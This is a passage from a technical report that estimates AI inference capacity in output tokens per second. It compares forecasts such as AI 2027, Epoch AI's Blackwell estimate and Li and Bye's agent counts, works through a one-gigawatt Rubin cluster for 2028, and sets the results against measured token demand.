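Moving from the first row to the second makes each copy five times as fast and reduces total output by only 13%. Moving to the third row reduces total output by more than 90%.

The forecast for the last quarter of 2027 assumes that the best model has shrunk to 2 trillion parameters. Its table lists 600,000 copies running at 430 tokens per second each, or 258 million tokens per second in total. The 10,000 chips have a combined bandwidth of 7.2 million terabytes per second, which allows 28 gigabytes of reads per token. That is enough to read one 25-gigabyte cache and a small share of the weights, so the table is consistent with the worked example.

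The summary's headline describes a million copies running at 50 times human speed. Each copy would generate 500 words, or about 667 tokens, per second, for a total of 667 million tokens per second, which is 2.6 times the figure in the table. At that rate, the same bandwidth would allow only 10.8 gigabytes per token, less than half the size of one cache. The headline could still be right if the smaller model's cache had also shrunk by more than half, which is plausible for a model with a fifth of the parameters. Otherwise, the table is the better guide to the forecast. It gives 430 tokens per second per copy, or about 320 words, which is 32 times the 10 words per second that Dean attributes to human thought.

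The calculation accounts for memory bandwidth but not for the imagined chips' arithmetic speed, which would probably hold output below the forecast in the first quarter of 2027. Generating 69 million tokens per second with that quarter's 10-trillion-parameter model takes 1.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s. This is 1.7 times the chips' peak speed at 8 bits, or 87% of peak if they compute twice as fast at 4 bits, and real systems are unlikely to get that close to peak. By the last quarter, arithmetic is no longer the problem, because the smaller model needs only about half of the 8-bit peak.

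The forecast's weakest assumption is its choice of chip, which has 7.2 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth for each H100-equivalent of computing speed, compared with 2.5 for Nvidia's Rubin. Rubin chips with the same total computing speed would therefore have only about a third of the forecast bandwidth.

A more compact cache, like Kimi K2.6's, would make up for much of this, because the company could generate the forecast number of tokens with far less bandwidth. Dean's 25 gigabytes for 20,000 tokens is about 1.25 megabytes per token, 36 times what Kimi K2.6 needs. The forecast speed of each copy is more doubtful. At 430 tokens per second, a pass lasts 2.3 milliseconds, less than half the fixed delay of 5 milliseconds in Epoch AI's fit to benchmark runs. The company would need speculative decoding or much shorter delays to reach that speed. Dean acknowledges that the forecast doesn't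 fully account for communication between chips, but expects the effect to be small.

Dean's estimate of world supply has held up better than the growth rate behind it. Dean assumed growth of 2.25 times a year, well below the 3.3 times a year since 2022 that Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. But Dean started from a higher base, expecting 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, compared with Epoch AI's count of about 15 million. If additions to that 15 million grow 2.5-fold a year, the stock will reach about 102 million at the end of 2027, close to Dean's forecast of 100 million.

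### Epoch AI's estimate for the world's Blackwell chips

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated the inference capacity of chips already sold. It counted 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s as of the end of 2025, which together made up about 40% of the world's AI computing speed. It assumed that all of them sit in racks of 72, which gives 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 GB300 racks, and that they all run Kimi K2.6.

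The output of one rack comes from the model of prefill and decode described earlier, corrected with benchmark data. At 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per request, a GB200 rack generates 400,000 output tokens per second, so 27,000 racks generate 10.8 billion. A GB300 rack does 4-bit arithmetic 1.5 times as fast but has the same bandwidth and the same 8-bit speed, which the model uses for attention. If only the work on the weights gets faster, a GB300 rack generates about 1.24 times as much as a GB200 rack, and the total comes to 21 billion. If all the arithmetic gets faster, the total is 23 billion. Epoch AI gives one significant figure:

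| Input and output tokens per request | Output tokens per second, worldwide | Simultaneous users at 35 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 14 million |

Shared equally, this would give each person on Earth between 150,000 and 7 million tokens a month. The capacity in the first row would be enough for about one person in 14 to be generating text with a trillion-parameter model at any moment.

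The April 2026 measurement implies a rate of about 101,000 output tokens per second per rack. At that rate, the world total for short prompts would be about 5 billion output tokens per second instead of 20 billion.

The other two rows depend more on how people use the chips, because Epoch AI assumes that no part of a prompt comes from cache. If 80% of each 128,000-token prompt did, the 500 million would rise to about 2 billion. Correcting the overcount in the attention formula would raise it further.

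The estimate excludes chips that provide 60% of the world's computing speed. These chips would account for less than 60% of total inference capacity, because they are largely older Nvidia chips, which lack fast 4-bit arithmetic and usually work in groups of eight, and other companies' chips, for which software is often less well tuned.

Epoch AI projects that capacity will grow about 3.4-fold a year to 2032, assuming a fixed model and context length. By the end of 2027, the estimate would be 230 billion tokens per second for short prompts and nearly 6 billion for the longest prompts. The same growth rate applies to all three rows, so the fortyfold gap between the first and the last stays constant.

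### Agents on the chips shipped through 2027

The newest forecast, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), estimates future chip supply from HBM, which Li and Bye treat as the bottleneck in chip production. They calculate how many GB300-equivalents the projected HBM shipments for 2025 through 2027 could supply, then multiply by the number of agents each GB300 can run at once. An agent here is one continuously running session of a system such as Claude Code.

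With today's most capable models, the chips could run between 33 million and about 170 million agents around the clock. Each agent would work 168 hours a week, or 4.2 working weeks of 40 hours, so together they would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, enough to match the hours of 8 billion employees.

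The benchmark behind the DeepSeek figure makes it possible to estimate the number of chips required. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that a GB300 sustained 57.5 agents in the first AA-AgentPerf results. Dividing 1.9 billion by 57.5 gives 33 million GB300-equivalents, which would hold about 9.5 billion gigabytes of HBM at 288 gigabytes each.

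Li and Bye's estimate of the number of chips would be lower with a slower speed target. NVIDIA published results at both 20 and 60 tokens per second. The figure of 57.5 agents per GB300 corresponds to 61,400 agents per megawatt, well below the 91,507 that Forkast gave for 20 tokens per second, so it is probably for 60 tokens per second. At 20 tokens per second, a GB300 would run about 86 agents, and the same total number of agents would need only 22 million chips.

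Sales data support the higher count. If the world's stock was 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and reaches 102 million at the end of 2027, companies will have added 97 million. That equals about 38 million GB300s when converted by 8-bit speed. This is reasonably close to 33 million, given that the two methods share almost no inputs.

Counting by gigabytes could also make the forecast too low. A Rubin chip has the same 288 gigabytes of memory as a GB300, so it would count as one GB300-equivalent, although it has 2.75 times the bandwidth and 3.5 times the 8-bit speed. If more of the chips shipped in 2026 and 2027 are Rubins, the same total memory could support more agents.

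With 33 million chips, the range for the most capable models means about one to five agents per chip. This is the least certain input because developers keep the sizes of these models secret. A vLLM test using recorded coding sessions gives the range some support. In that test, 16 GB300s ran 48 agents on Kimi K3, a large open model, or three per chip.

The same test suggests a much lower number for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The test's contexts were about five times as long as those in AA-AgentPerf, and each GB300 ran 21 V4 Pro agents. The 33 million chips would then support about 700 million V4 Pro agents and 100 million Kimi K3 agents. Part of the large gap between the two models in the published forecast may therefore come from measuring V4 Pro on shorter sessions.

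Stewart (2026), in the October 8 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, calls the figure of nearly 2 billion an upper bound. That holds for the two kinds of model in the forecast, but the total could be higher for smaller models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, uses a third as many active parameters as V4 Pro during decoding and stores less than a fifth as much cache per token.

**Chips available to run agents.** The forecast covers chips that makers could produce, and Li and Bye caution that data-centre construction could delay their use. In the forecast, all of these chips run agents. In a separate revenue calculation, Li and Bye use a 20% share for paying customers. If only that share of the chips were available, they would support about 380 million V4 Pro agents or between 7 and 34 million agents running the most capable models.

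Hours worked are only a loose guide to how much labour these agents would supply. The agents often work faster than people, which would make the forecast too low, but the quality of their work varies. Epoch AI's *Publications* page lists a November 2026 test in which six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, attempted real tasks from the organisation's work, and none met its standard for an employee.

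### The forecasts in one unit

The forecasts are easiest to compare in output tokens per second, but this requires assuming an average output rate for the agents in the newest forecast. An agent with a nominal speed of 50 tokens per second spends much of its time waiting for tools and for the chips to read its prompts. In vLLM's test of V4 Pro, each agent averaged about 12 output tokens per second if output made up 0.3% of all tokens, the share in the median request. At that rate, 1.9 billion agents would generate about 23 billion output tokens per second, and 33 million to 170 million agents would generate 0.4 billion to 2 billion.

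The table below also corrects for model size and prompts. The fourth column gives all input and output tokens that the chips process, converted to the number of Kimi K2.6 tokens that would take the same arithmetic on the weights. The last column gives this number per chip.

| Chips and model | H100-equivalents | Output tokens per second | All tokens per second, at Kimi's size | The same, per H100-equivalent |
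|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's training cluster, GPT-4 | 7,900 | 3 million | 47 million | 5,900 |
| AI 2027, last quarter of 2027, 2-trillion-parameter model | 1 million | 258 million | 16 billion | 16,000 |
| Blackwell chips at end of 2025, Kimi K2.6, 8,000-token prompts | 8.7 million | 20 billion | 180 billion | 21,000 |
| Same chips and model, 128,000-token prompts | 8.7 million | 500 million | 65 billion | 7,400 |
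| Chips shipped 2025–2027, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 83 million | about 23 billion | – | – |

The last row has no converted figure because most of its input comes from cache, which takes up memory but very little arithmetic.

In the other rows, output differs by a factor of nearly 7,000, but arithmetic per chip differs by a factor of less than four. Forecasters who used quite different methods therefore made similar assumptions about how much work a chip can do. Those assumptions could all be too optimistic, because the rack measured in April 2026 processed about 5,000 tokens per second per H100-equivalent, slightly below the lowest figure in the table.

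The rest of the spread comes from what each forecast counts. The Blackwell chips amount to 1,100 times as many H100-equivalents as GPT-4's cluster. AI 2027's 2-trillion-parameter model takes 63 times as much arithmetic per token as Kimi K2.6, which lowers that forecast. The treatment of prompts matters as much. Davidson and Dean assume in effect that the chips only generate text, while Epoch AI assumes they also process between 8 and 128 new input tokens for every token they generate.

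Most of the difference between the last two forecasts comes from their different dates and workloads. If capacity grows 3.4 times a year, Epoch AI's estimate for the longest prompts would rise from 500 million tokens per second to 5.8 billion by the end of 2027. With 80% of each prompt cached, the total would be about 26 billion, compared with 23 billion for Li and Bye's V4 Pro agents. The close match is partly luck, because V4 Pro has a much smaller cache than Kimi and the two estimates cover different sets of chips.

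Only Dean sets chips aside for work other than inference. In Dean's forecast for the last quarter of 2027, the leading company uses 35% of its computing power for research experiments and 20% for training. The remaining 45% goes to inference: 22% to generate training data, 13% to serve customers, 6% to run the AI researchers and 4% to monitor the other systems. If the rest of the world divided its chips the same way, Epoch AI's 20 billion tokens per second would fall to about 9 billion, and customers would get fewer than 3 billion of those.

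## A worked estimate for a future cluster, tested against the past

Companies usually announce future clusters in gigawatts, so a forecaster has to convert power into chips before using any of the methods above. The estimate below does this for a one-gigawatt cluster that opens around 2028. The estimate is original to this report, and only its inputs come from the sources named. A gigawatt would be a modest site for a leading developer by then. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and expects to reach the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027.

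### From a gigawatt to a number of chips

The estimate uses Nvidia's Rubin chip, which the company says is in full production. Rubin comes in racks of 72. Hashrate Index, a trade site, says one rack draws about 190 kilowatts in its efficient setting and 230 at full performance. The midpoint, 210 kilowatts, is about 2.9 kilowatts per chip. *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, a guide from the server maker 2CRSi, gives a similar figure of roughly 24 kilowatts for a server with eight of the same chips, or 3 kilowatts per chip.

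Dividing a gigawatt by 210 kilowatts gives about 4,800 racks, but network switches, storage and other equipment also need power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) multiplies server power by 1.14 to cover them, with a 90% range of 1.00 to 1.35. This leaves about 4,200 racks, or 300,000 chips.

The calculation assumes that the gigawatt is IT power, the power that the computing equipment can draw. Some announcements instead give the power of the whole site, which includes cooling and is 1.1 to 1.7 times as high. Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that OpenAI's disclosed gigawatts are IT power. If the 2028 figure covered the whole site, the cluster would have only 177,000 to 273,000 chips.

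Epoch AI used the same kind of conversion to estimate that OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts equaled 1.74 million H100-equivalents. It also estimated 1.64 million from OpenAI's cloud spending and the rental price of chips. Converting power into chips therefore seems fairly reliable. By 8-bit speed, 300,000 Rubins equal about 2.7 million H100s, so this site would have one and a half times the computing capacity of OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025.

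By 2028 the site might instead hold Rubin Ultra, the next version. TechRadar's *Megawatt-class AI server racks may well become the norm before 2030* reports that a Rubin Ultra rack could draw up to 600 kilowatts, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure* lists 576 GPUs in each. These are separate pieces of silicon, several to a package, and each would draw about one kilowatt. NVIDIA used to count Rubin the same way, and called the current 72-chip rack the NVL144. Rubin needs 1.3 to 1.6 kilowatts per piece, so a gigawatt of Rubin Ultra would contain about 30% to 50% more silicon, well short of the nearly threefold gain suggested by a comparison with whole Rubin chips. The estimate leaves out this possible gain because the plans are from 2025 and may have changed.

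The 300,000 Rubin chips have these totals:

| | Whole cluster |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic at 4 bits | 1.05 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP/s |
| Arithmetic at 8 bits | 5.25 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s |
| Memory bandwidth | 6.6 million TB/s |
| Memory | 86 million GB |

These are dense speeds, not the higher inference speed that Nvidia advertises.

### Two models and two kinds of request

The models of 2028 don't exist yet, so the estimate uses two sizes. The smaller model is the size of Kimi K2.6, with 32 billion active parameters and a trillion in total. The larger is hypothetical, with ten times as many of both. Both store their weights at 4 bits. If the number of layers grows with the fourth root of model size, as in Erdil's rule, the larger model's cache is 1.8 times as big, at about 62 kilobytes per token. Attention then takes about 4.2 times as much arithmetic, because the model has more heads as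 well as more layers.

The estimate also uses two kinds of request, each with 1,000 output tokens. The short one has a new prompt of 8,000 tokens. The long one is a turn in a coding session, with 128,000 input tokens, 96% of them from cache, as in the AgentX recordings.

For the smaller model, Todd's two divisions give a compute ceiling of 164 billion tokens per second and a bandwidth floor of 13 million. Both are a tenth as high for the larger model. The batching equation narrows the range between ceiling and floor considerably. The next table applies the formulas from the Kimi example to a Rubin rack, with prefill and decode overlapping and no speculative decoding. Times are per request, and the last column covers the whole cluster.

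| Active parameters | Request | Arithmetic | Cache reading | Most output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion | Short | 0.38 ms | 0.19 ms | 10.9 billion |
| 32 billion | Long | 2.0 ms | 2.9 ms | 1.4 billion |
| 320 billion | Short | 2.9 ms | 0.34 ms | 1.4 billion |
| 320 billion | Long | 9.3 ms | 5.1 ms | 450 million |

Only the smaller model's long sessions are limited by bandwidth. A rack can hold about 4,500 of them, and each would get 76 tokens per second. The larger model's long sessions take more memory, so a rack can hold only about 2,000. At that batch size, reading the weights takes 1.6 milliseconds per request and reading the cache takes 5.1, and the total is still less than the time for arithmetic.

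Making the model ten times larger cuts output by a factor of 7.7 for short requests but only 3.2 for long ones. In long requests, most of the arithmetic is attention, which grows more slowly than the parameter count.

### From the bound to tokens served

**Efficiency.** The estimate assumes that a rack reaches between 14% and about 60% of the bound from the batching equation. The high end comes from Epoch AI's fitted efficiencies. The low end comes from the GB200 racks that SemiAnalysis measured in April 2026, which produced about 101,000 output tokens per second out of a possible 744,000. The middle value is 29%, the geometric mean of the two, which is the appropriate average for factors that multiply.

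Long sessions probably belong nearer the bottom of the range. In vLLM's test of Kimi K3, each GB300 produced at most 140 output tokens per second. Rubin has about three times the speed and bandwidth, so a similar system might produce 420 per chip. The table's bounds are 4,800 tokens per second per chip for the smaller model and 1,500 for the larger one. Kimi K3's total size is between theirs, so 420 would be between 9% and 28% of its bound.

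**Chips that serve users.** AI companies also need chips for research and training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between inference and research in 2025. For Anthropic that year, Epoch AI cites press reports of $4.1 billion spent on training, and infers $2.7 billion of inference costs from a gross margin of 40% on revenue of $4.5 billion. By that estimate, 40% of Anthropic's computing budget went to serving users.

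Subtracting only the chips needed to train the next big model would greatly overestimate how many are left for users. OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, about three quarters of its reported cloud spending. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs made up 9.6% of that $5 billion, or 7% of the cloud spending. Experiments and other research made up the rest of the $5 billion. Final runs were also a small share of research computing spending at the Chinese developer Z.ai (12.3%) and at MiniMax (22.6%).

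The answer also depends on whether the count includes the Microsoft servers that run OpenAI's models. Epoch AI thinks these might add as much as 25% to OpenAI's fleet. Including the full 25% would raise the share serving users in 2025 from 50% to 60%.

More recent evidence is hard to interpret. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, reports that Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, on revenue of $17 billion. If serving users had still cost 60% of revenue, as in 2025, it would have cost $10.2 billion, more than the whole computing bill. Anthropic's margin on inference must therefore have improved, but it could have been 50% or 75%, and the share of computing spent on users would be very different in each case.

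A gigawatt at Google or Meta might serve fewer chatbot users. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Google DeepMind uses about 40% of Google's computing capacity for training, and Google also rents many of its chips to other companies. Roughly half of Meta's chips run the systems that choose posts and advertisements.

The estimate assumes that, on average across all of a developer's sites, between 30% and 70% of chips serve users. A single site could fall well outside this range, because a developer could easily use it entirely for training or entirely for serving users.

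**Busy hours.** Operators can fill quiet hours with other work. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) cites a source who says Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs. If a company counts those quiet hours as research, the division above has already removed them, and subtracting them again as idle time would double-count them. Breakdowns and spare capacity for sudden demand still reduce output. The estimate assumes that serving chips are busy 60% to 95% of the time, a range based on judgement rather than measurement.

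The estimate also assumes that the site is finished. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that new hardware took about three months to install, and said later that year that it took weeks. A very large site would probably open in stages.

### Combining the ranges

The low and high values for chips per gigawatt come from the ranges for rack power and other equipment. The middle values are rounded.

| Factor | Low | Middle | High | High / low |
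|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips per gigawatt | 250,000 | 300,000 | 360,000 | 1.4 |
| Share of the bound that the system reaches | 14% | 29% | 60% | 4.3 |
| Share of chips serving users | 30% | 46% | 70% | 2.3 |
| Share of hours busy | 60% | 75% | 95% | 1.6 |

The middle percentages multiply to 10%, so the cluster's average output is about a tenth of its bound. With the smaller model and short requests, the cluster produces 1.1 billion output tokens per second, enough for about 31 million simultaneous users at 35 tokens per second each. It produces about 140 million tokens per second with either the smaller model on long sessions or the larger model on short requests, and 45 million with the larger model on long sessions.

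Multiplying all the low values together, and then all the high ones, gives a 23-fold range for the smaller model on short requests. That range is much too wide if the factors are independent. If each factor has a 5% chance of falling below its low value, the chance that all four do is about one in 160,000.

Independent errors partly cancel. If each factor is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same multiple, and follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the ranges combine like this:

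(ln *R*)<sup>2</sup> = the sum of (ln *r*)<sup>2</sup> over all factors

Here *r* is the high value of one factor divided by its low value, and *R* is the same ratio for the final answer. The four factors give an *R* of 5.9, so the range runs from about 450 million to 2.7 billion tokens per second.

When the factors' distributions are less convenient to combine, a forecaster can simulate them. Epoch AI (2026) draws random values for the uncertain inputs many times, calculates the answer for each draw, and reports the 5th and 95th percentiles. Simulation can also handle a question with two possible answers, such as whether a gigawatt includes cooling. Epoch AI uses one meaning in 90% of the draws and the other in 10%.

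A simulation can also include factors that move together. In its model of Anthropic, Epoch AI gives the spending figures for 2024 and 2025 a correlation of 0.5. In the 2028 estimate, efficiency and busy hours could be correlated, since strong demand fills the quiet hours and makes batches larger. A correlation of 0.5 between them widens the range from 5.9-fold to 7.1-fold.

The table lists the estimates from widest to narrowest. Its six-factor rows add model size and type of request, each of which changes the bound about fivefold on average.

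| Estimate | Low | High | High / low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model's floor to smaller model's ceiling | 1.3 million | 164 billion | 120,000 |
| Smaller model's floor to its ceiling | 13 million | 164 billion | 12,000 |
| Six factors, extremes multiplied | 9 million | 5.2 billion | 550 |
| Smaller model, short requests, extremes multiplied | 230 million | 5.2 billion | 23 |
| Six factors, combined as independent | 42 million | 750 million | 18 |
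| Smaller model, short requests, combined as independent | 450 million | 2.7 billion | 6 |

All figures are in tokens per second. The 164 billion includes input tokens, while the last four rows count only output.

The 18-fold range doesn't include the central estimate of 1.1 billion for the smaller model on short requests, because that estimate applies only when both conditions hold. A forecaster who knows the model and workload should use the row for that case instead of the range, which is for someone who knows neither.

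Model size and type of request affect the estimate most. Each accounts for about 31% of the sum of squared logarithms, while efficiency accounts for 26% and chips per gigawatt for less than 2%. For a fixed model and workload, knowing the exact number of chips would narrow the range only from 5.9-fold to 5.7-fold, while knowing the efficiency would narrow it to 2.8-fold. Better data on rack power would therefore help much less than a good measurement of how a large operator's racks perform.

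A quicker version of the same check is to change one input at a time. Epoch AI was unsure how much of Anthropic's fleet consisted of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Raising their share from 20% to 80% lowered its estimate of Anthropic's computing capacity by only 15%, so there was little reason to research the share further.

### A prediction from 2024

We can test a similar calculation against the past, because Todd's 2024 post contains enough to predict how fast Nvidia's Blackwell chips would run a later model, Kimi K2.5. The post implies that a B200 would process 1,060 to 1,850 tokens per second with GPT-4 at 16 bits. Todd also expected throughput to be inversely proportional to active parameters, and Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion, compared with GPT-4's 280 billion. The prediction for Kimi is therefore 9,300 to 16,200 tokens per second per chip, counting input and output tokens equally, as Todd's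 post suggests.

In April 2026 SemiAnalysis measured a peak of 12,587 tokens per second per chip for Kimi K2.5 on GB200s, also counting input and output. The middle of the predicted range is about 12,300, 3% lower.

This accuracy was mostly luck. The post described individual B200s working at 16 bits, and knew nothing of how well a 72-chip rack would run a sparse model at 4 bits. SemiAnalysis' other tests of Kimi show how much those differences matter:

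| System | Tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|
| Prediction from the 2024 post | 9,300–16,200 |
| B200, weights as ordinary 4-bit integers | 1,800 |
| B200, weights in NVFP4 | 3,900 |
| GB200 in a rack of 72 | 12,587 |

The B200 with integer weights is the closest match to the system in the post, because it can't use the chip's fast 4-bit arithmetic. For that system, the middle of the prediction is about seven times too high.

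Sparsity probably caused most of this error. Active parameters fall 8.75-fold from GPT-4 to Kimi, but total parameters, which determine memory traffic for large batches, fall only 1.8-fold. Scaling by total parameters would have given a much closer estimate of about 2,500 tokens per second, roughly 40% above the measurement. This method would be wrong, however, for a system limited by arithmetic.

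Gains from precision and rack-scale links then offset the error. Using NVFP4 slightly more than doubled the B200's throughput. Moving to a rack of 72 chips roughly tripled it again, although each GB200's rated speed is only about 10% higher than a B200's. Some of that gain may come from better software for large racks instead of the links, and the published results don't separate the two. The tests also ran at different times, so the individual factors are approximate.

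Correcting only one of these errors would have made the prediction worse. Todd mentioned that changing from 16 to 8 bits could roughly double throughput. Including that doubling would have raised the prediction to between 19,000 and 32,000 tokens per second, well above the measured rate.

The match also depends on counting input tokens. With eight input tokens for each output token, the GB200s generated about 1,400 output tokens per second per chip. The prediction would have been 7 to 12 times too high as an estimate of output tokens alone.

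The 2028 estimate avoids two of these mistakes, because it assumes the chips read all the parameters and it counts input separately. But its efficiency figure comes from Blackwell racks running today's software. Rubin could do much better if its links or software bring another large gain, or much worse if new models suit the hardware badly. Allowing a further factor of three in either direction for such changes would widen the range for the smaller model on short requests from 6-fold to 17-fold, or about 270 million to 4.5 billion output tokens per second.

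## How forecast capacity compares with projected demand

No public source directly measures demand for AI tokens. Companies and analysts instead publish how many tokens AI services have processed. These counts can't exceed what the chips could produce at the time, and they leave out any requests that providers turned away.

### Counts of tokens processed

Google publishes the largest total for a single company. In May 2026 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said it was processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, or about 1.2 billion per second (Fortune, 2026). According to Interconnects' *People use AI more than you think*, the total covers all of Google's AI products and all types of data, so it includes images and sound as well as text.

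A year earlier the total was 480 trillion a month, so it grew 6.7-fold. Epoch AI describes the growth as around tenfold, which is more than these two figures imply. Tunguz (2025), in *Is Token Consumption Growth Slowing Down?*, pointed out that Google's monthly total was rising by 250 trillion tokens each month in early summer 2025 but by only 107 trillion each month between July and October, when it reached 1.3 quadrillion. The monthly increase then recovered to about 260 trillion, but growth from October to May was equivalent to only 4.4-fold a year.

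Google also reports the traffic that outside developers and companies send directly to its models. This traffic rose 4.6-fold in a year, from 7 billion tokens per minute in the third quarter of 2025 to nearly 32 billion in the same quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*).

In May 2026, Epoch AI cited an estimate by the research firm Exponential View that put the world total at 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or 5 billion per second. Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy*, which summarizes a later Exponential View report, gives a mid-2026 total of more than 30 quadrillion a month, or 11 billion per second, up 14-fold in a year. At that growth rate, the total would rise from the first figure to the second in just under four months, so the two are compatible if the first describes early 2026.

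Traffic on the routing service OpenRouter has grown much faster. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports 5.4 trillion tokens for the first week of December 2025 and 250 trillion for the last full week of November 2026. It also estimates how much traffic comes from agents by scoring each customer key on seven signals, such as how often the key calls tools and how long it pauses between requests. Keys that behave like agents sent 19% of tokens in December 2025 and 79% in November 2026, though they made only 21% of the requests. In October their average request had 86,200 tokens, compared with 3,500 for keys that behave like people.

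| What the count covers | Date | Tokens per second | Growth over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all products | May 2026 | 1.2 billion | 6.7× |
| Google, direct developer traffic | Third quarter of 2026 | 530 million | 4.6× |
| OpenRouter | Late November 2026 | 410 million | 46× |
| World, Exponential View | Cited in May 2026 | 5 billion | About 10× |
| World, Exponential View | Mid-2026 | 11 billion | 14× |

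Two other disclosed volumes are smaller. OpenAI's developer service averaged 8.6 trillion tokens a day, or about 100 million per second, in October 2025, according to the investment firm a16z. The FinOps Foundation, which studies technology spending, reports that AT&T's usage rose from 8 billion to 27 billion tokens a day in about six months, a rate equivalent to 11-fold growth in a year.

OpenRouter's growth is a poor guide to growth in global inference. 凤凰网's *AI开始替人类调用AI！token用量已是人类5.2倍* (2026), a Chinese news article from August, cites an estimate by OpenRouter's chief operating officer that the platform handled 28 trillion tokens a week, about 1% of the world's inference. If its share were still 1% in late November, the world would have been processing 41 billion tokens per second. That is nearly four times Exponential View's mid-year figure, so OpenRouter has more likely gained share.

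### Extrapolating from software engineers

Epoch AI also estimated demand from the heaviest users, software engineers, by calculating how many tokens they would use if those who already use AI daily used it as intensively as staff at Meta or Apple. It started with an estimate of 30 million engineers worldwide, from a range of 20 to 50 million. In a 2025 survey by the programming site Stack Overflow, 47% of developers used AI every day, which implies about 14 million daily users.

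Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. With 25 input tokens for each output token, that is roughly a million output tokens per employee per day. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day. If 80% of input comes from cache, as Epoch AI assumed, $300 a day would buy about 5 million output tokens and their input from Claude Opus 4.7, or 25 million and their input from Kimi K2.6.

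| Assumed use by each engineer | Output tokens per day | Total output tokens per second | Total cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's average | 1 million | 160 million | $62 billion to $310 billion |
| Apple's limit, spent on Opus | 5 million | 820 million | $1.5 trillion |
| Apple's limit, spent on Kimi | 25 million | 4.1 billion | $1.5 trillion |

Epoch AI rounds the range to between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. The last column multiplies the same inputs by 365 days, pricing Meta's tokens at Kimi's rates for the low figure and Opus rates for the high one.

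Measured by cost, the upper end is far above current demand. Business Engineer puts the annualised revenue of the whole generative AI industry at $175 billion in mid-2026, about a ninth of what these engineers alone would spend at Apple's limit. That limit is also a maximum for some of Apple's engineers, not an average. Uber lets each engineer spend up to $1,500 a month, about a sixth of Apple's limit, and this already puts Uber in the top 10% of 70,000 American businesses for AI spending per employee.

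Even the low end, 160 million output tokens per second, looks high compared with the token counts. At 25 input tokens for each output token, it means about 4.2 billion tokens per second in total, which is most of what Exponential View counted for all AI use worldwide. At the same ratio, 4.1 billion output tokens per second would mean a total of more than 100 billion.

Other errors make the estimate too low. Meta's average includes employees who don't write software, so its engineers probably use more than a million output tokens a day. The survey dates from mid-2025, and daily use has probably spread since. The estimate also leaves out every other occupation. It is therefore more useful as a guide to how far demand could grow if one profession adopted the habits of its heaviest users than as a measure of demand in 2026.

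Epoch AI adds that chips would struggle to meet this demand at 128,000 input tokens per request, because it estimates capacity at that length to be only 500 million output tokens per second. But it calculated demand using requests with 25,000 input tokens. Longer prompts cost more, so each engineer's budget buys fewer output tokens. Recalculated for 128,000-token prompts, demand across all the engineers is about 30 million output tokens per second at Meta's usage and 1.1 billion at Apple's limit spent on Kimi. With 80% of each prompt cached, as in the demand estimate, capacity at that length would be about 2 billion, enough to meet even the high estimate if the chips did nothing else.

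### Supply and demand in the same unit

Forecasters usually give supply in output tokens, while most demand figures count both input and output tokens, including cached input. Epoch AI converted Google's total to output tokens, but appears to have compared Exponential View's 5 billion directly with its own estimate of output capacity. By that comparison, the world's Blackwell chips would meet only a tenth of demand with the longest prompts. The next table instead converts the 5 billion to output tokens by dividing it by the number of tokens processed for each output token.

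| Input and output tokens per request | Supply, output tokens per second | Demand, output tokens per second | Supply divided by demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 560 million | 36 |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 190 million | 31 |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 39 million | 13 |

The apparent shortage becomes a large surplus, but these supply figures assume that every Blackwell chip serves users around the clock at Epoch AI's fitted efficiency. The one-gigawatt estimate used a middle value of about half that efficiency and assumed that 46% of chips serve users and are busy 75% of the time. Applying those assumptions here cuts supply to about a sixth, which is still about six times demand for short requests but only about twice demand for long ones.

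Caching would raise the second ratio. If 80% of each long prompt came from cache, supply would be about nine times demand. That assumption fits agents because 99% of their tokens on OpenRouter are input. ifeng (凤凰网) reports that nearly 70% of the average agent request came from cache.

The ratios also depend on chips and models that the comparison leaves out. Older chips and other makers' chips could raise supply by up to 2.5 times. Larger models would lower it. The surplus for short requests would disappear if the average token cost six times as much to serve as one from Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI's price comparison suggested that GPT-5.5 costs nearly four times as much. Many of Google's tokens probably come from much smaller models, so the average could be well below that.

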